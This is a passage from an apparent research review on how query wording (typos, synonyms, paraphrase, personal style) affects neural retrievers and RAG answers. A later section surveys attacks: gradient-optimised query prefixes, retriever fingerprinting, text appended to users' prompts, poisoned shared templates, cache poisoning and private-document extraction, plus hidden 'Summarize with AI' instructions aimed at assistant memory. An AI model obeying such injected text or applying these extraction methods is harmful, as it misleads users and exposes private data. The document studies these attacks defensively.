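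To imitate keyword searches, Li and colleagues only removed stopwords, since the T5 model that Penha and colleagues had trained to shorten questions was no longer available. This lowered performance by between 3% and 10% on MS MARCO, where the queries are already short and there is little to remove. The effect was larger for some models on data sets of full questions, so a tester who used only MS MARCO would miss the problem. BGE-M3's performance fell by about 20.5% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA, more than Contriever's on both. This fits what Hagen and colleagues saw on ANTIQUE, which also consists of full questions.

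GTE was the most consistently stable of the eight across all five kinds of change and among the best on unaltered queries. Its makers have not published enough about its training to explain why. A retriever's robustness to one kind of change poorly predicts its robustness to another. For example, BGE-M3 handles typos far better than Contriever but handles missing stopwords worse.

### Why synonyms did so little harm on BRIGHT

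Synonyms lowered the GTE model's score by over a fifth on MS MARCO but raised it on BRIGHT. Abdallah and colleagues altered all of the about 1,400 queries in BRIGHT's twelve tasks and ran them through four retrievers. They replaced one to three words per query with WordNet synonyms, paraphrased whole queries, lengthened or shortened them, and inserted one or two unrelated words. They call the insertions adversarial, but they did not choose the words to mislead a particular model.

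GTE's average nDCG@10 rose from 23.3 to 24.5 with synonyms and to 24.3 when unrelated words were inserted. BGE, a small encoder related to BGE-M3, kept 98% to 99% of its score under every kind of change. Inserting unrelated words lowered E5-Mistral's score from 17.9 to 16.9. ReasonIR started with the highest score of the four, 24.1, but had the largest drops, falling to 18.7 with synonyms (a drop of 22.4%) and to 19.8 with unrelated words.

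Query length is the most obvious reason the two studies disagree about GTE. One synonym replaces about a sixth of an average MS MARCO query, whereas BRIGHT queries are often complete forum posts or programming problems. Their average length ranges from 92 to 819 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the task, so even three synonyms replace at most about 3% of an average query. The rest of a long post also keeps the meaning clear when a synonym is bad. "What is blackness energy" is a different question from the original, but a paragraph about the expansion of the universe would still be about dark energy after the same swap.

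Length may not be the whole explanation, though, because Li and colleagues describe synonyms as disruptive on all their data sets, including HotpotQA, which has long questions.

Changes in ranking also affect scores differently on MS MARCO and BRIGHT. An MS MARCO query has 1.1 relevant passages on average. If the only relevant passage slips from first place to second, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.63. Most BRIGHT tasks have several relevant documents per query, so one can slip with less effect. BRIGHT is also much harder. With an average score of 23 out of 100, a retriever must be scoring close to zero on many queries, and those scores can hardly fall. A random change to the ranking can still raise them, which offsets some of the losses on other queries.

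This makes GTE's gain less impressive. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that broad pretraining helps GTE tolerate noisy wording, and that some replacements may have added useful search terms. Both explanations are possible, but the gain is only 1.2 points, they give no margin of error for it, and inserting words unrelated to the query produced nearly the same gain. It is safer to conclude that a few odd words in a long query did GTE no measurable harm.

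BGE's stability may be partly due to its input limit. It reads at most 512 tokens, so an edit past that point in a very long post cannot affect its results. The limit can't explain all of the stability, because the average query is under 200 tokens in nine of the twelve tasks.

None of these differences accounts for ReasonIR, which lost as much from a few words in a long post as the retrievers in the Li study lost from one word in six. Abdallah and colleagues think it learned to rely on carefully structured queries because it was trained on them. Synonyms can't be a general problem for ReasonIR, since its loss on MS MARCO was within five points of every other model's. The damage also depends on more than how much of the query changes. Across the four models, paraphrasing did less damage than synonyms or inserted words, even though a paraphrase usually alters many more words. Clumsy synonyms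 and unrelated insertions both add words that don't fit their surroundings, which may be the common factor.

The ReasonIR test should be repeated before its result is treated as a weakness of reasoning-trained retrievers in general. ReasonIR was the only such model of the four tested, and DIVER, the strongest retriever in the rest of the study, was not among them. A developer who compared ReasonIR and GTE only on the original queries would choose ReasonIR, which led by 0.8 points, but with a few synonyms in each query GTE led by 5.8. Abdallah and colleagues describe this as a hidden trade-off between robustness and effectiveness, but four models are too few to establish one, and GTE comes close to having both.

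### Two shoppers looking for one product

All these tests alter a query by a general rule. People differ in more systematic ways, because each has habits of sentence structure and spelling. Liang and colleagues built PersonalQuery-Benchmark to test whether such habits alone can change search results. It contains 6,516 queries for musical instruments, video games and baby products on Amazon. Each query has one correct answer, a product that the user had reviewed.

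To describe how each person writes, the researchers first took users with at least 30 sentences of reviews for a product and reduced each sentence to grammatical patterns, such as "adjective modifying a noun" and sequences of three parts of speech. A neural network then mapped each sentence to a point in a 16-dimensional space. Training moved sentences by the same person closer together and sentences by different people about the same product further apart, so that a sentence's position would reflect style more than subject.

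A person's sentences form a cloud in this space. The researchers described each cloud by its centre μ and its spread Σ, and measured the distance of a new sentence z from the centre as

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Dividing by the spread makes a given distance count for less in directions where the person's style varies a lot. If D² is at most 26.3, the sentence lies in the region that should contain 95% of what that person writes. The researchers checked this on held-out sentences and dropped any user for whom fewer than 80% fell inside the region.

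Next, a small language model wrote many queries for each product. Every query had to contain the same five core terms, each exactly once, and could not add other facts about the product. Only the grammar and connecting words could vary. In the paper's illustration, two shoppers want the same lactose-free strawberry yoghurt at the same price. One lists the attributes, and the other begins "I am looking for" and puts them in a longer sentence.

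To match queries to people, the program took two users of the same product and looked for a query that was typical of one but not the other. The query had to lie inside the first user's region and outside the second's, and be at least 2.7 times as probable under the first user's style as under the second's. The program did the same for the second user. If several pairs of users qualified, it kept the pair whose styles differed most. The two final queries also needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 according to a separate embedding model.

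The spelling errors are personal as well. One program corrected each user's old reviews, and another compared the two versions and classified the errors. The researchers then calculated how often a user makes each kind of error in each grammatical setting:

P(error e in setting r) = errors of kind e in r / all errors in r

For instance, if 12 of a user's 20 spelling errors in nouns were swapped letters, the estimate for swaps in nouns would be 60%. The program used these estimates to misspell that user's own query. In the yoghurt example, "lactose-free" becomes "lacseto-free".

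This design allows comparisons between two people's queries for the same product, which differ in grammar but share their main terms, and between one person's clean and misspelled queries, which differ only in spelling. Flip@K suits the comparison between people particularly well because neither person's query is the original, so an average drop from one to the other would mean little.

Liang and colleagues ran the queries through seven systems. Five are retrievers: word-matching, dense, hybrid, learned sparse (which matches words but weights them with a neural network) and late-interaction (which keeps a vector for each word, as ColBERT does). The other two are re-rankers based on large language models, a type the Penha study did not include. Results changed measurably even though the product and the five core terms stayed the same. The systems differed clearly in their sensitivity to grammar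 and to spelling errors, and those that found the right product most often were not necessarily the most stable.

The sensitivity to grammar is the more surprising finding, because the queries differ so little. In a word-matching system, the five core terms add the same amount to a product's score in both queries, so any change must come from connecting words such as "looking" or "with". A misspelling is a much bigger change, because if one of the five terms is misspelled, about a fifth of the useful part of the query no longer matches anything.

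It is harder to say how often ordinary shoppers would notice. The benchmark overstates the typical difference in style because it uses the two most dissimilar users for each product, but it understates the difference in vocabulary because real shoppers don't start from the same five terms. The similarity threshold of 0.9 probably also makes dense retrievers look steadier, because it removes pairs that an embedding model would place far apart. The benchmark also assumes that people's habits in reviews carry over to the search box, where many type only a few keywords. Full sentences are more plausible as requests to a shopping assistant.

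A flip can also be harmless. The benchmark accepts only one product per query, but a shop may stock several that fit all five terms. If a change in wording moves the target from tenth place to eleventh and an equally suitable product replaces it, the pair counts as a flip, but the shopper loses nothing. Flips therefore measure instability more directly than they measure harm.

### Results by model family

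The table below combines these results with the earlier ones for BM25 and its re-rankers. Figures are relative drops in nDCG@10. The figures for dense retrievers are for MS MARCO unless the cell names another data set, and the figures in the first two rows are for the 43 TREC queries, which search the same passage collection. The last two rows use only PersonalQuery-Benchmark results, which measure change differently. "Not tested" means no study in this section tested the combination.

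| Model family | Misspelling | Synonym | Paraphrase | Word order or grammar | Reduction to keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48% | included under paraphrase | 18% | 0% | 6% |
| BERT and T5 re-rankers with BM25 | 42% and 36% | included under paraphrase | 18% and 14% | 2% and under 1% | 9% and 10% |
| Small dense encoders (Contriever, BGE-M3) | 42% and 17% | 22–27% | 13–20% | about 3% for Contriever on Natural Questions | 3–10%; 20.5% for BGE-M3 on Natural Questions |
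| General-purpose dense retrievers based on language models (Qwen3, Linq, GTE) | 6–12% | 22–27%; no loss for GTE on BRIGHT | 13–20% | GTE close to the small encoders on Natural Questions | 3–10% |
| Reasoning-trained dense retrievers (ReasonIR, DIVER, ReasonEmbed) | 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed | 22–27%; 22% for ReasonIR on BRIGHT | 13–20% | tested, no separate figure | 3–10% |
| Learned sparse, late-interaction and hybrid retrievers | sensitivity differs by system | not tested | not tested | sensitivity differs by system | not tested |
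| Re-rankers based on large language models | sensitivity differs by system | not tested | not tested | sensitivity differs by system | not tested |

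## Why small changes in wording move the ranking

Misspelling one word cuts BM25's score on the TREC queries by nearly half, while swapping two words doesn't change it. Both results follow from BM25's formula. A neural model's losses are harder to explain because they depend on millions of learned parameters, and some of the proposed explanations are much better supported than others.

### Losing the rarest word

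A misspelled word usually matches nothing in BM25, and rare words carry the most weight, so the damage depends on which word has the error. Ghasvarianjahromi, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure*, use a simple formula for the weight of a word t:

idf(t) = log((n + 1) / (nₜ + 1))

Here n is the number of documents and nₜ is the number that contain t. BM25 programs use slightly different versions of this formula. Suppose someone searches a million passages for "sydney climate average". If 999 passages contain "sydney", 9,999 contain "climate" and 99,999 contain "average", the weights are 6.9, 4.6 and 2.3. If a passage is of average length and contains each matching word once, the rest of the BM25 formula equals 1 for each of those words, so the passage's score is the sum of their weights.

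| Passage about | Query words in it | Correct query | "sydeny climate average" | "sydney climate avrage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's climate | sydney, climate | 11.5 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| House prices in Sydney | sydney, average | 9.2 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Melbourne's climate | climate, average | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |

A typo in "average" leaves the correct passage in first place, but a typo in "sydney" moves the Melbourne passage above the correct one, along with every other passage that contains both "climate" and "average". If those two words occur independently, there are about 1,000 such passages, so a re-ranker that receives the top 100 would not receive the correct passage.

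The example also shows why query length is only a rough guide to fragility. "Sydney" is one word in three but carries half the weight. A longer query usually spreads the weight over more words, but it is still fragile if its results depend on one name.

The kind of typo should make little difference to BM25, since "sydeny" and "sydnwy" both fail to match "sydney". In Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 study, BM25's mean reciprocal rank fell by 33% to 37% for each of five kinds of typo. Replacing a word with a synonym causes a different problem, because passages no longer gain points for the original word, while passages that use the synonym in another sense do gain points.

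### Words in unfamiliar pieces

BERT can process words outside its vocabulary, so people expected it to handle typos well. Its tokeniser, WordPiece, has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and parts of words. It splits any other word by taking the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of the remainder, and so on. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives an example of a good split, "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", and a bad one, "natuee" (a misspelling of "nature") into "nat", "ue" and "e".

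BERT splits text into pieces and has a learned vector for each one, so a typo changes its input a great deal. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) gives the example of "information", which is a single piece. The misspelling "infromation" becomes four pieces, "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion", which have little to do with information.

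To find out how common this is, they put one typo in each of 6,975 MS MARCO queries and repeated this ten times. In 77% of cases, the original and misspelled versions differed by two or three pieces, out of an average of about seven. The more pieces differed, the further the query's vector moved and the more the retriever's score fell.

Zhuang and Zuccon call the tokeniser the root cause of the problem, but their own results suggest that it is only part of it. They compared BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds a vector for each word from its letters and has no word pieces. They also trained both models with and without misspelled queries. The figures are mean reciprocal ranks on queries with typos:

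| Dense retriever | Ordinary training | Training with typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.136 | 0.228 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.159 | 0.263 |

On correct queries, all four scored between 0.325 and 0.331, so BERT with ordinary training lost 0.189 to typos. Replacing the tokeniser recovered 12% of that loss, while keeping it and training on typos recovered 49%. The lack of misspellings in the training data therefore seems to matter more than how the tokeniser splits misspelled words. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because a strange sequence of pieces does less harm once a model has trained on similar ones.

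### Training queries and user queries

MS MARCO supplies about half a million training queries, and few of them contain typos. Zhuang and Zuccon suspect that its makers removed most of the typos. In one example that remains in the development set, a real user typed "sydeny climate". Zhuang and Zuccon's dense retriever did not rank the relevant passage in its top 1,000 for this query, but ranked it 127th after training with artificial typos.

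Names are a particular problem because each one may occur only a few times in training. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) found that a dense retriever lost more performance when the misspelled word was rarer in the training set. Its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO fell from 0.281 to 0.151 with typos in random words, and to 0.105 with typos only in phrases, usually names, that the query shared with the relevant passage.

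When an important query word was misspelled, the neural retriever did better with the typo than with the word deleted. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas attribute this to typos that leave most of the word's pieces intact. For example, the tokenizer splits "robustnessd" into "robust", "ness" and "d". Such a misspelled word adds nothing to a BM25 score.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes the same weakness in matching place names. A dense retriever puts "OKC" close to "Oklahoma City", although the two share no sequence of letters. But it may not put "Montegomery" close to "Montgomery", which a simple comparison of letter sequences would easily match. This is because a dense retriever learns which words people use for the same thing, and similar spelling is only weak evidence of that.

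The mismatch may also help explain why retrievers based on large language models handle typos better. These models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which contains many spelling errors. Li and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but did not test it.

### Small shifts and close scores

A dense retriever ranks documents only by their inner products with the query's vector, so a tiny shift in that vector can change the ranking if two scores are close. In this invented example, vectors have two numbers instead of the hundreds or thousands a real retriever would use. A small change in wording moves the query's vector from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.75, 0.66).

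| Passage | Vector | Score, original query | Score, variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.984 | 0.965 |
| B | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.960 | 0.978 |
| C | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.600 | 0.660 |

The two query vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.997, yet A and B change places. C stays third because its score was far below the others. For a query q that moves to q′, the new margin between A and B is

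q′ · (A − B) = q · (A − B) + (q′ − q) · (A − B)

The old margin was 0.024 and the shift changes it by −0.037, leaving −0.013. The direction of the shift matters as much as its size, because a shift that changed both scores by the same amount would leave their order unchanged. This is one reason Hagen and colleagues could find models with fairly stable vectors but unstable rankings.

How often a small change in wording alters a real ranking depends on how close the passages' scores are. Among millions of passages, many will score nearly the same as the one in tenth place. Misspellings can also cause large shifts in the query's vector. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) reports that they move it closer to irrelevant passages than to the right ones.

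Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues worked out part of the theory for a simple word-matching retriever that loses query words at random, as might happen on a poor network connection. The top document changes when its score margin over any rival becomes negative. They showed that these margins approximately follow a joint normal distribution, which makes it possible to estimate the probability of a wrong result. Their proof covers missing words but not typos in a dense retriever, where the misspelled word still affects the vector.

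### Does crowding make a retriever fragile?

A retriever might have small margins and unstable rankings if its vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Li and colleagues checked seven retrievers for this alignment by calculating the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of passage vectors from each. A high average means the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

The more crowded retrievers were more fragile. On MS MARCO, average similarity correlated at 0.91 with the loss from misspellings, 0.92 with the loss from word swaps and 0.97 with the loss from synonyms. The correlations for misspellings and synonyms were also strong on Natural Questions (0.92 and 0.85), but weaker on HotpotQA (0.75 and 0.71). For paraphrases, the correlation was clear only on HotpotQA.

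With only seven retrievers, a correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.99. The retrievers are also not fully independent, since ReasonEmbed is built on Qwen3, another of the seven.

Li and colleagues then tested whether crowding causes the fragility by training the smallest Qwen3 retriever on MS MARCO with a penalty for similar passage vectors. The penalty cut the average similarity on the finance set FiQA from 0.801 to 0.139 and left nDCG@10 at 35.5 out of 100. But the retriever did not become consistently more robust to any of the five kinds of rewording.

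If crowding were the main cause, spreading the vectors out should have helped. More likely, something else produces both the crowding and the fragility, perhaps the training data or the training method. The geometry of inner products also suggests why the penalty might do nothing. Adding the same vector c to every passage p makes the passages more alike, but

q · (p + c) = q · p + q · c

so every score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Average similarity can therefore rise or fall a great deal without affecting any margin.

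The experiment trained only a few added weights in one small model, so it doesn't rule out a role for geometry in other models. It does show that lowering average similarity is not enough by itself. A high average is still a useful warning that a retriever needs testing for typos and synonyms.

Two other explanations have less support. The first is model size. Larger Qwen3 retrievers tend to be steadier, and differences in design are less likely to be the reason because the models belong to one family. But there are only three sizes, and nobody has shown what the larger models do differently. The second is how strongly each model's layers can amplify a change in their input, which in theory should predict fragility. Li and colleagues measured this and found no significant correlation with any of the losses.

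### Word order and the direction of attention

Transformers combine information from different words through attention. In BERT-style encoders, each word's vector depends on the words on both sides of it, while in most large language models it depends only on the words before it. Retrievers built on these language models usually use the vector at the last position to represent the whole query.

Li and colleagues suggest that this could make such retrievers more sensitive to word order. In "who plays the doc in back to the future", the words before "doc" are "who plays the". Swapping "plays" and "back" changes them to "who back the", which alters the vector for "doc" and for the words after it. In an encoder, "doc" still has the same words around it after the swap, though in different positions.

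The evidence is mixed. GTE uses attention in both directions and lost little from word swaps, which fits the idea. BGE-M3 also uses attention in both directions, but it was not consistently steadier than the language-model retrievers.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by converting the smallest Qwen3 retriever to bidirectional attention and training it on MS MARCO. The converted model showed no consistent gain in robustness. It may have needed far more training, so the test doesn't refute the hypothesis, but there is little reason to choose a retriever based on the direction of its attention.

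### When a typo derails the plan

In generative retrieval, a model generates a document's identifier from the query, one code at a time, instead of comparing vectors. *Lost in Decoding?* (Mekonnen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, PAG (Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval), on MS MARCO. Each passage has an identifier of eight codes, each drawn from 2,048 possible codes.

At every step, PAG keeps the 100 most promising partial identifiers and discards the rest. If the beginning of the right identifier is not among them, no later step can recover it. To reduce this risk, PAG first gives every passage a quick score based on 64 tokens stored for that passage. The 1,000 highest-scoring passages form a plan, and partial identifiers that could still lead to one of them get a bonus.

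A typo can change most of the plan. On average, only 31 of the top 100 planned passages stayed the same after a misspelling, compared with 77 after a word swap. When a relevant passage drops out of the plan, its identifier no longer gets a bonus, so PAG is more likely to discard the passage early.

In this April 2026 stress test, misspellings lowered mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO by about 41% for PAG and about 48% for RIPOR, an earlier generative system. But TAS-B, an older dense retriever that does not generate identifiers, lost about 44%, so generative retrieval cannot be the main reason for losses of this size. Recent dense models lost 18% to 26%.

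That range is well above the 6–12% that Li and colleagues found for Qwen3, Linq and GTE on MS MARCO. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the gap, since PAG loses about 40% on both mean reciprocal rank and nDCG@10. The studies tested different models and may have generated typos differently, so it is safer to compare losses within one study than between the two.

Mekonnen and colleagues also measured how much of PAG's loss comes from the plan. They gave PAG the misspelled query together with the plan for the correct one. This recovered only 0.016 of the 0.165 points of nDCG@10 that PAG had lost on MS MARCO, or about 10%. On the 2019 TREC queries it recovered 0.058 of 0.217, or 27%. Most of the loss remains even with a good plan, because the step that writes the identifier still works from the misspelled query. Testing a correct query with a bad plan would show how much a bad plan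 alone can lower the score.

Mekonnen and colleagues suggest that the plan changes partly because PAG's tokeniser, like BERT's, splits misspelled words into unfamiliar pieces. They have not tested this by changing the tokeniser.

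## Queries optimised to mislead a retriever

The typos, word swaps and paraphrases in these experiments did not depend on the retriever under test, but an attacker tailors an optimised query to one retriever. Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Here the attacker wants the right passage to disappear from the results or a chosen wrong one to replace it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, distinguishes white-box access, which includes a model's parameters, from black-box access, in which the attacker can only send queries and observe the results. Usually the attacker may add only a few tokens before or after the query and must leave the user's own words unchanged. The added tokens need not make sense or preserve the query's meaning.

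### Pushing the query in a chosen direction

The attacker tries to move the query's vector away from the right passage r and towards a chosen wrong passage w. If q is the query and a is the added text, the general aim is to find an a of at most n tokens that minimises

loss(a) = λ × sim(a + q, r) − sim(a + q, w)

Here sim is the similarity of two vectors, and λ is the weight on pushing r away. The attack fully succeeds if w enters the top k results and r drops out of them.

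A typo moves the query's vector in an arbitrary direction, whereas an attacker searches for text that changes the gap between the two scores. There are more than 10²² possible five-token additions from a vocabulary of 32,000, too many to try one by one. An attacker with a copy of the model can use its gradient, which estimates how the loss would change with each small change to the input, to pick promising replacements.

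### An early case: GGPP

*Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack of this kind, Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP). The attacker needs the right passage, the wrong passage and the embedding model's gradients, but not the rest of the collection. The researchers consider this practical, and it is if the system uses an openly available embedding model and the attacker knows which one.

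They tested GGPP on four collections, covering film and television actors (from IMDB), basketball players, books and Nobel laureates. They took 1,000 entries for each and used templates to turn details such as names and birth years into queries and passages. They attacked four embedding models. For the three that were general language models (GPT-J, Mistral and Qwen), the attack put five tokens in front of each query. For the fourth, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which was built for retrieval, it put ten. The table gives the percentage of attacks that put the wrong passage first, followed by the percentage that put it anywhere in the top ten.

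| Collection | GPT-J | Mistral | Qwen | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 68.4 / 88.6 | 30.6 / 41.6 | 29.8 / 45.7 | 22.5 / 22.5 |
| Basketball players | 31.3 / 59.6 | 11.3 / 29.6 | 25.5 / 52.6 | 28.5 / 28.9 |
| Books | 43.3 / 63.8 | 38.1 / 58.8 | 25.3 / 61.8 | 18.7 / 19.8 |
| Nobel laureates | 60.2 / 77.9 | 28.8 / 50.0 | 29.6 / 65.0 | 71.6 / 71.6 |

These rates cover only queries for which the model had found the right passage before the attack. GPT-J did so for only 51.5% of the IMDB queries, so its column describes a retriever that few people would use. SFR-Embedding-Mistral's column is the most informative, because that model found the right passage in its top ten at least 96.9% of the time. On three of the four collections, the attack put the wrong passage first for between 20% and 30% of the queries, even with the longer prefix.

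Two features of the test probably helped the attacker. Passages from one template differ mainly in names and dates, so their vectors are likely to lie close together. GGPP also starts its search from words in the wrong passage. If the prefix keeps some of those words, the query is partly about the wrong subject, and a retriever that responds to them is working as intended.

Hu and colleagues also trained two probes to detect attacked queries from activity inside the model. SATe uses the attention weights from every layer, while ACT uses only the output of the last layer, which is 11 to 28 times less data. For each collection, they mixed 100 attacked queries with 100 queries that had harmless prefixes taken from the correct passage, and kept 40% of the mixture for testing. SATe detected 82.5% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model and collection, and at least 85% of the queries it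 flagged were attacks. ACT detected 78.6% to 98.9%, and at least 81% of the queries it flagged were attacks.

Those alarm figures would not apply to a live service, because half of the test queries were attacks. Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless queries, and one query in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 queries, it would catch 95 attacks and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The harmless examples also contained no typos or clumsy wording, which the probes might mistake for attacks.

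### Attacks without the model's gradients

*DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) describes an attack that does not need gradients. It starts with a pool of candidate endings for a query, combines and changes them, and keeps those that move the wrong document closer to the top. Wang and Yu tested it on 100 queries and 1,000 documents from each of four collections, with a standard BERT model as the retriever. The table again shows the percentage of attacks that moved the wrong document into first place and into the top ten.

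| Collection | Random ending | GGPP | DeRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0 / 11.5 | 14.6 / 45.8 | 19.8 / 57.3 |
| FiQA | 1.1 / 12.2 | 10.5 / 48.0 | 12.6 / 52.0 |
| FEVER | 1.0 / 15.2 | 12.2 / 54.5 | 18.5 / 51.5 |
| MS MARCO | 34.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 100 | 57.0 / 100 |

DeRAG did about as well as GGPP, using endings that averaged fewer than three tokens. The MS MARCO row is weak evidence because even random endings put the wrong document first a third of the time. Small differences elsewhere also mean little. On FEVER, for instance, GGPP's success rate for the top 20 was 40.8%, lower than its rate for the top ten, which is impossible within a single set of rankings.

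The method took hundreds or thousands of search steps per query and relies on similarity scores that a public service may not show, so it depends on the system more than "black-box" suggests. It also works on BM25, where the wrong document reached the top ten in 81% to 99% of attacks. This is unsurprising, because adding a rare word to a query raises the score of every document that contains it.

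Wang and Yu also report that a text classifier could hardly tell their altered queries from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.20. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a random altered query as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.50. At 0.20, the classifier usually rated the clean query as more suspicious, so reversing its ratings would give 0.80. The attack fooled that classifier, but the result doesn't establish that the queries are hard to detect.

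### Identifying a hidden retriever

Optimised queries can also reveal which retriever a service uses. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, tested this on 53 retrievers, of which the attacker had access to 19. The attacker had to name each retriever if it was one of the 19 and otherwise report it as unknown.

When a system showed its full rankings, an attacker using 20 ordinary queries identified the retriever every time. The attacker compared the system's results with each candidate retriever's results on the same passages. One query was enough if the attacker could see the top ten results in order, so even retrievers that agree on the main results differ in the details of their rankings.

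Optimised queries were more useful when the researchers could see less of a system's output. They built separate queries for each candidate retriever, so that a question about one subject would fetch passages about an unrelated one only if the system used that retriever. They identified the retriever in 94.3% of the systems when they could see three unordered passages, and in 92.5% when they could see only the language model's answer. In the answer-only test, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were on the unrelated subject if the guess was right and 3.8 if it was wrong.

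They then installed OpenWebUI, a popular RAG application, on their own machines. It uses a language model to turn each message into search queries before retrieval. The attack still identified 83.0% of the retrievers, but this rewriting weakened the optimised queries. Among those aimed at the correct retriever, the share that filled all three top results with passages on the unrelated subject fell from 96.3% without rewriting to 84.2% with it. The researchers had first asked the application to leave the next message unchanged, so a rewriter that ignored such requests might weaken the queries more. A re-ranker made little difference, probably because all 100 of its candidates were often on the wrong subject.

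The attack had an advantage in that test because the collection covered only two subjects, computer science and a *Harry Potter* novel. Any query that moved away from computer science was likely to retrieve text from the novel. Garra and colleagues think this explains six of the nine errors, in which the attack named the wrong retriever.

### Who would attack through a query?

A person who adds misleading text to their own query usually gets a worse answer and harms nobody else. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AIP* that attacks that require controlling a user's query are often unrealistic. This objection is reasonable for an ordinary search box, but it fails where someone else can add to the query, where users share part of the system, or where the sender gains from the result.

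**Text inserted into another person's prompt.** *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a compromised browser plugin, or a server between the user and the assistant, that appends text to every query. The text contains a question the attacker chose, and the aim is to make the assistant answer that question wrongly instead of answering the user. The attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on average when the attacker had also planted passages in the collection, but 45.8% of the time with the added text alone.

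Microsoft (2026) found that companies already insert text into other people's prompts. The links behind some "Summarize with AI" buttons carried hidden instructions, such as telling the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These were plain instructions aimed at the assistant's memory, so they are evidence that text can be inserted this way, but not that anyone does it to mislead retrievers.

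**Shared prompt templates.** People copy ready-made instructions from public sites and add their own questions. Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote templates that looked helpful but steered certain questions towards planted documents. One template asked for affordable medicines and led questions about parasites to a document promoting a particular drug. The attack succeeded in 92% to 95% of cases on three collections, and in 76% on the medical one after the researchers changed five words of the template. The attack needs five planted documents, and nobody tested whether people would notice anything odd. Many of the published percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the tests used few queries.

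Some services save money by storing answers in a cache shared between users and reusing one whenever a new query's vector is close enough to an earlier query's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, built harmful queries whose vectors resembled those of innocent questions. Someone who later asked the innocent question received the stored answer to the harmful one in about 86% of tests. The attack also worked on caching services from Amazon (81%) and Microsoft (88%). Giving each user a separate cache stops the attack but loses much of the saving. *LaCache* (2026) reports a defence that blocked every attempt in a related attack with almost no loss of speed.

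**Probing a system.** The sender of a probing query benefits from it directly. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) notes that existing attacks for extracting private documents from RAG systems all use queries sent from an ordinary user account. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) optimises each new query to move away from everything the attacker has already seen, so that the retriever fetches something new, and adds an instruction telling the language model to repeat it. With a fixed number of queries, it recovered up to 96.9% of a private collection. It was the best attack on four of five systems that screened both queries and answers, recovering between 50.7% and 96.3% on those four. Identifying a hidden retriever is also a form of probing, which an attacker could use to prepare a further attack and a customer could use to check what a provider is running.

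### What attacks reveal about everyday use

Everyday reliability depends on how often people type each query, and security depends on the worst query that an attacker can produce:

everyday loss = Σ P(q) × loss(q), over the queries people type

worst-case loss = max loss(q), over the changes an attacker may make

Users are usually very unlikely to type an optimised query, so an attack success rate of 20% doesn't mean that the retriever fails for a fifth of its users.

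The two kinds of test also measure different failures. A typo does harm whenever the right passage drops in the ranking, whatever replaces it, but most of these attacks succeed only if one chosen passage rises. A retriever could lose 40% of its score to typos and still almost never promote a particular wrong passage by accident, so attack success rates shouldn't be compared with relative drops in score, or used to choose the retriever that best handles ordinary misspellings.

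Random variations, by contrast, can miss rare harmful queries, so even the worst result from many ordinary wordings is a poor substitute for a deliberate search. If one five-token prefix in a million misled a retriever, there would be more than 10¹⁶ harmful prefixes, yet a test of 1,000 random ones would have only a 0.1% chance of including any. In the DeRAG results outside MS MARCO, random endings put the wrong document first at most 1.1% of the time, while optimised endings did so 13% to 20% of the time.

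Ordinary variations are the more useful test for a search box where people type their own queries. A system also needs tests with optimised queries if it accepts text from plugins, links or shared templates, reuses answers between users, or holds private documents. These tests need to run on the whole pipeline, because a step such as query rewriting can change the outcome.

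## From a reworded query to a different answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the user sees the language model's answer and may never see the ranking, so a change in the ranking does harm only if it makes the answer worse. Several research groups have measured both retrieval quality and answer quality, and most found that a large part of the loss in retrieval quality carries over to the answers. The language model is also sensitive to the query's wording, even when the retrieved passages stay the same.

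### What happens after a missed passage

Suppose someone asks "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne?" and the casual wording makes the retriever miss the right passage. The model may still answer correctly if it learned in training that Stephen King wrote the novel. It may instead take another author's name from a wrong passage, or reply that the passages don't contain the answer. Some systems can search again and find the right passage.

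Let h be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the right passage, a the accuracy of the answers with that passage, and m the accuracy without it. Then

accuracy = h × a + (1 − h) × m

If rewording lowers h from h₀ to h₁ and changes nothing else,

loss = (h₀ − h₁) × (a − m)

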